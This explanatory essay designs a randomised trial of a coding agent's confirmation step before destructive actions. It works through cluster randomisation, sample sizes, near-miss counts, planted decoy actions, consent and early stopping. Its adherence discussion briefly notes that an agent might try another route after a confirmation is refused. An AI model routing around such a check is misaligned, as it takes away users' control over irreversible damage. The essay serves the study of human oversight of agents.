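Suppose the vendor of a coding agent wants to know whether to turn on a new confirmation step for all its business customers. The step appears before the agent deletes data that has no backup, overwrites a project's shared history, sends files outside the organisation, or makes a permanent change to a live system. It shows what will be lost and prompts the user to type the name of the target. All other actions follow the user's existing settings. Wu and colleagues, who surveyed developers about their approval habits, similarly suggest letting low-risk actions proceed and requiring approval for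 risky ones.

The trial lasts six months, in which each developer runs about 100 sessions. These are the choices, scored for the vendor's decision:

| Domain | Choice | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Eligibility | All developers at organisations that agree to take part, with whatever agent versions and actions they use | 4 for users, 5 for agents and actions | Most sessions contain nothing dangerous, so the trial must be very large |
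| Recruitment | The vendor asks each organisation once, then enrols its developers automatically | 4 for users, 5 for actions | Organisations that agree may be more careful than others |
| Setting | Developers' own computers, code and accounts | 5 | Accidents do real damage |
| Organisation | An ordinary software update with the usual documentation | 5 | Some administrators will misunderstand the step |
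| Flexibility of delivery | Administrators can add exceptions, but can't change the wording | 4 | The step will differ between organisations, which makes a null result harder to explain |
| Flexibility of adherence | Users can approve without thinking or switch to bypass mode, and the agent can try another route | 5 | The measured effect shrinks |
| Follow-up | Routine logs, plus one question a month to each team about damage | 4 | Logs miss some harm, and the question may make people more careful |
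| Primary outcome | Serious harm, such as lost data, leaked secrets or a long outage | 4 | Harm is rare, and experts must confirm each case |
| Primary analysis | Every session, with teams compared as assigned | 5 | The result understates the benefit to people who leave the step on |
| Comparator (proposed) | Present settings, whatever they are | 5 | The two groups may differ very little |

Retyping the target's name doesn't lower the adherence score, because it is part of the intervention.

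*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the people who judge outcomes not know which group a case came from. Approval prompts would reveal the group, so someone would have to remove them from each log before the experts see it. The experts also shouldn't work for the vendor, which has a stake in the result.

Under the guidelines, the interfaces should also be identical apart from the treatment. The comparison group would therefore see a dummy prompt, which few people see at present. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, used a better method in a trial of pop-up alerts. The hospital software generated and recorded alerts for the comparison group but never displayed them. An agent could likewise log each moment when the confirmation step would have appeared, so that researchers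 can compare what happened next in both groups.

Although the trial would use existing software and logs, it would add work for the customers' administrators, who would have to answer questions about the step and help to investigate accidents. Jin and colleagues point out that trials built into routine care often transfer burdens from researchers to frontline staff.

### Assigning teams together

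Randomising individuals gives the most information per person, and Jin and colleagues recommend it unless there is a strong reason to randomise groups. Shared systems are one such reason. Suppose ten developers use the same database, and five of them have the confirmation step. If an agent deletes the database, all ten lose work, so the trial records the same harm in both trial arms.

The researchers could attribute the damage to the session that caused it, but colleagues also copy each other's settings and habits. Wilson and colleagues faced a similar problem because they randomised patients, so the same clinician could treat patients from both groups. They worried that clinicians would learn from the alerts and change how they treated all their patients. They enrolled 20% more patients to compensate, but acknowledged that a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

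Cluster randomisation avoids most of this by assigning whole groups. The groups should be teams that share code, data or accounts, or whole organisations if every team depends on the same live systems. Anyone who joins a team during the trial gets that team's assignment. Medical trials of software prompts often use cluster randomisation. O'Brien and Weinfurt, in *The Embedded Pragmatic Clinical Trial Ecosystem*, list one that randomised 92 hospitals to test prompts about antibiotic choice.

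A stepped-wedge trial, like the Norwegian trial of the surgical checklist, would eventually give every team the confirmation step, in random order. Customers might prefer that, but sessions with the step would come mostly from later months, when the agent may have changed.

Suppose that four equal groups of teams start without the confirmation step and adopt it one group at a time over the next four months. From the third month, a new model reduces accidents from 2 to 1 per 10,000 sessions. Even if the step has no effect, sessions without it will average 1.7 accidents per 10,000 and sessions with it 1.1, an apparent reduction of 35%. Analysts can correct for this by comparing teams within the same month, but the first and last months allow no such comparison because all teams are in the same condition. A parallel trial, in which half the teams have the step throughout, suits a product that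 changes this quickly.

### How many sessions the trial needs

Suppose that serious harm occurs in 1 session in 10,000 under present settings, and that the step halves it. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this effect (the trial's power) at the usual 5% significance level. The number of sessions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the risk under present settings, 0.0001, and p₂ is the risk with the step, 0.00005. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

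- With unrounded values, the first term is 7.85.
- The term in square brackets is 0.00009999 + 0.00005, or about 0.00015.
- The squared difference is 0.00005², or 0.0000000025.
- So n = 7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.0000000025, or about 471,000 sessions.

The whole result would then depend on about 47 accidents in one group and 24 in the other.

The formula treats every session as independent, but sessions by the same developer resemble each other. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters, in this case developers. With m sessions per developer, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

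1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99

That raises the requirement to about 937,000 sessions, or 9,370 developers, in each group.

A correlation of 0.01 sounds small, but it is very pessimistic for such a rare outcome. It would arise if 1% of developers had all the accidents, at a rate of one per 100 sessions, and everyone else had none. If developers' underlying risks varied less, with a standard deviation equal to the average risk, the correlation would be about 0.0001. The unit of assignment matters too:

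| Unit assigned | Sessions per unit | Correlation | Design effect | Sessions per group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One developer | 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 937,000 |
| Team of 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.99 | 5.2 million |
| Team of 10 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1.10 | 518,000 |
| Organisation with 1,000 developers | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 11.00 | 5.2 million |

The vendor could estimate the correlation from past accidents, but the estimate would be rough because there are only a few dozen of them. A sensible target would be between the two team figures.

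Bypass mode further increases the number of sessions needed. If a quarter of sessions never show the step, and it halves harm in the rest, harm falls by only 37.5% overall. Detecting that reduction takes about 907,000 sessions per group before allowing for clustering.

The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold, 0.005, for new claims about AI, because early studies can set precedents. That would raise the required sample size from the basic 471,000 to about 799,000. But the guidelines allow a looser threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 participants per group, so this trial could reasonably keep 0.05.

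A large vendor could probably run a trial of this size, since the trial of open patient records covered 4.5 million ordering sessions. A small vendor would need to measure a more common outcome.

### Counting near misses

The trial could count near misses, as Adelman and colleagues did. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a measure from software logs. Researchers choose a type of error and a time limit, and search for actions that someone quickly reversed. They interview the people involved soon afterwards to check whether each event was a mistake, and adjust the search to remove false positives. In a single year, clinicians in one health system cancelled almost 386,000 orders within 30 minutes, so such measures can supply plenty of events.

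For an agent, a near miss might be an action after which the user restores a file, undoes a code change or replaces an exposed password within 30 minutes. If near misses were ten times as common as serious harm, the basic requirement would fall from 471,000 sessions to about 47,000. But if only 76% of them were real mistakes, as in the hospital study, and the step didn't affect the rest, a 50% reduction in real mistakes would appear as a 38% reduction in near misses. The trial would then need about 88,000 sessions per group.

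The bigger weakness of counting near misses is that the count includes only mistakes that someone noticed and could undo. A confirmation step that made people watch the agent more closely might increase the number of near misses while reducing serious harm. Near misses are therefore useful as a secondary outcome here but risky as the primary outcome.

### Planting imitation dangers in real sessions

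The other option is to simulate the dangerous moments. At a random point in the six months, the study software sends one fake action through each developer's permission settings, as if the agent had proposed it. For example, the action might be to delete a folder whose name suggests a customer backup. The command can't change anything, and the real agent receives no record of it.

The outcome is the share of these decoys that get through, either because the user approved them or the settings let them run without asking. It therefore covers allow-rules and bypass mode, which Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers left out. As soon as a decoy is stopped or gets through, the software tells the user it was a test, so that they don't start restoring backups.

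Suppose that 90% of decoys get through under present settings, in line with the earlier estimate that prompts catch about 10% of dangerous actions across all sessions. To detect a fall to 80%, the same formula gives 197 decoys per group. If developers work in teams of ten, each receives one decoy, and the correlation within teams is 0.05, the trial needs about 285 developers per group. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 990 per group. Both numbers are far smaller than the 9,370 developers needed to measure serious harm.

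Random timing would also help to test for approval fatigue, which Wu and colleagues list as a hypothesis for future research.

The smaller trial is more explanatory in several domains:

| Domain | Counting harm | Using decoys | Reason for the change |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Eligibility: actions | 5 | 2 | Researchers choose which dangers to imitate |
| Recruitment: actions | 5 | 1 | The study supplies the actions, not the agent's work |
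| Flexibility of adherence: agents | 5 | blank | The agent didn't propose the action, so it can't look for another route |
| Follow-up | 4 | 3 | Users know that a prompt may be a test |
| Primary outcome | 4 | 2 | Letting a decoy through stands in for harm |

The scores for setting, organisation, flexibility of delivery and the comparator stay the same, because developers are still doing their own work with their own settings. The decoy trial is therefore much more pragmatic than a laboratory study.

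It would provide almost no evidence about real accidents, though, because with 285 developers per group running 100 sessions each, the researchers should expect about four serious accidents in total. A vendor could use decoys to choose between several versions of the step, then test the best one in the larger trial.

### Consent and deception

If every developer had to volunteer, the trial would lose many of the people who pay least attention to prompts. Wilson and colleagues did not ask patients for consent, because their ethics boards considered the alerts a minimal risk and telling patients about their kidney injury would have changed the care of the comparison group. In the trial of open patient records, the health system Montefiore Einstein planned to inform clinicians by email and through the software. A similar approach could work here. The organisation would give permission, and each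 developer would receive a notice and a way to keep their data out of the study.

However, it can be hard to tell in advance whether a prompt is a minimal risk. The kidney alerts made no overall difference to a combined outcome of death, dialysis and worsening injury (21.3% with alerts and 20.9% without). But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without. The researchers decided to separate the hospitals this way only after seeing the data, so chance may explain part of this difference. Even so, Coons reports that the result made Wilson think twice about studies that are "obviously" minimal risk. An independent ethics board should review the agent trial too, even though vendors often change permission settings without such a review.

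Another problem with decoys is that they deceive people at work. The guidelines require ethics approval and a debriefing afterwards. Telling everyone in advance that occasional tests may appear would lessen the deception, but might make both groups more alert than usual. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge staff. The researchers should therefore give employers only totals for large groups.

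A developer might also mistake a truly dangerous action for another decoy and approve it. Limiting each developer to one decoy makes this less likely, and the notice should tell developers to reject anything they would reject outside the study.

### Withholding a step that may work

At the assumed rates, the comparison group would have about 94 serious accidents during the full-sized trial, and the group with the step about 47. Allowing those extra 47 accidents can be justified because the comparison group keeps the protection it already had, and without a trial the vendor might leave everyone on those settings for longer. Comparison teams should remain free to add their own safeguards, and the vendor can offer them the new step afterwards, as the guidelines suggest for AI tools.

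The objection also assumes that the step does more good than harm, an assumption that has failed in trials of hospital software. Penn Medicine describes a trial in which almost 2,000 clinicians got either a nearly unavoidable alert about a risky drug combination or the existing intervention by a pharmacist. The alert led to the desired response 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the existing intervention. The ethics board nevertheless ended the trial after six months because four patients in the alert group had their treatment delayed.

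An agent's confirmation step could cause similar delays. An agent repairing a failed payment system at night might wait hours for someone to type a name. The primary outcome therefore includes long outages as well as deleted data, because counting only the agent's harmful actions would miss damage from waiting.

### When to stop early

An outside board should examine the results halfway through. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold for stopping at a p-value of 0.001 or less if the alerts worked and 0.005 or less if they did harm. The higher threshold for harm makes sense because it lets the board act on weaker evidence when participants are in danger.

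With these thresholds, the agent trial would probably run to the end even if the step worked as hoped, because halving harm would typically produce a p-value of about 0.05 at the halfway point. Stopping then would protect some teams sooner, but the estimate would be based on half as many accidents and would tend to exaggerate the benefit.

The board shouldn't rely on p-values alone. A handful of serious delays would justify a review, as it did in the drug-alert trial, long before any statistical test could detect a pattern. The board should also see separate results for small and large organisations. The halfway analysis in the kidney-alert trial combined all six hospitals, which could hide harm confined to two of them.

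### Model updates during the trial

This trial should give every model update to both groups on the same day, record the version used in each session, and leave the confirmation step unchanged. The guidelines recommend keeping one model version throughout, but that would leave customers with an outdated agent for six months.

If an update accidentally disables the confirmation step for two weeks, the main analysis should include those weeks, because customers would experience such failures too. Wilson and colleagues excluded patients who enrolled during a two-week software upgrade that stopped their alerts. That exclusion is better suited to testing whether an alert works when it appears, and the agent trial could report a similar analysis as a secondary one.

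If a model update at the start of the trial halved the accident rate in both groups, the planned number of sessions would produce half as many accidents, and the trial's power would fall from 80% to about 51%. The researchers can guard against this by continuing until they have recorded about 141 accidents across both groups, instead of stopping on a fixed date.

The trial would still provide little evidence on whether the step works better with one version than with another. According to the guidelines, testing for such a difference takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. The published result should therefore list the versions and dates it covers.
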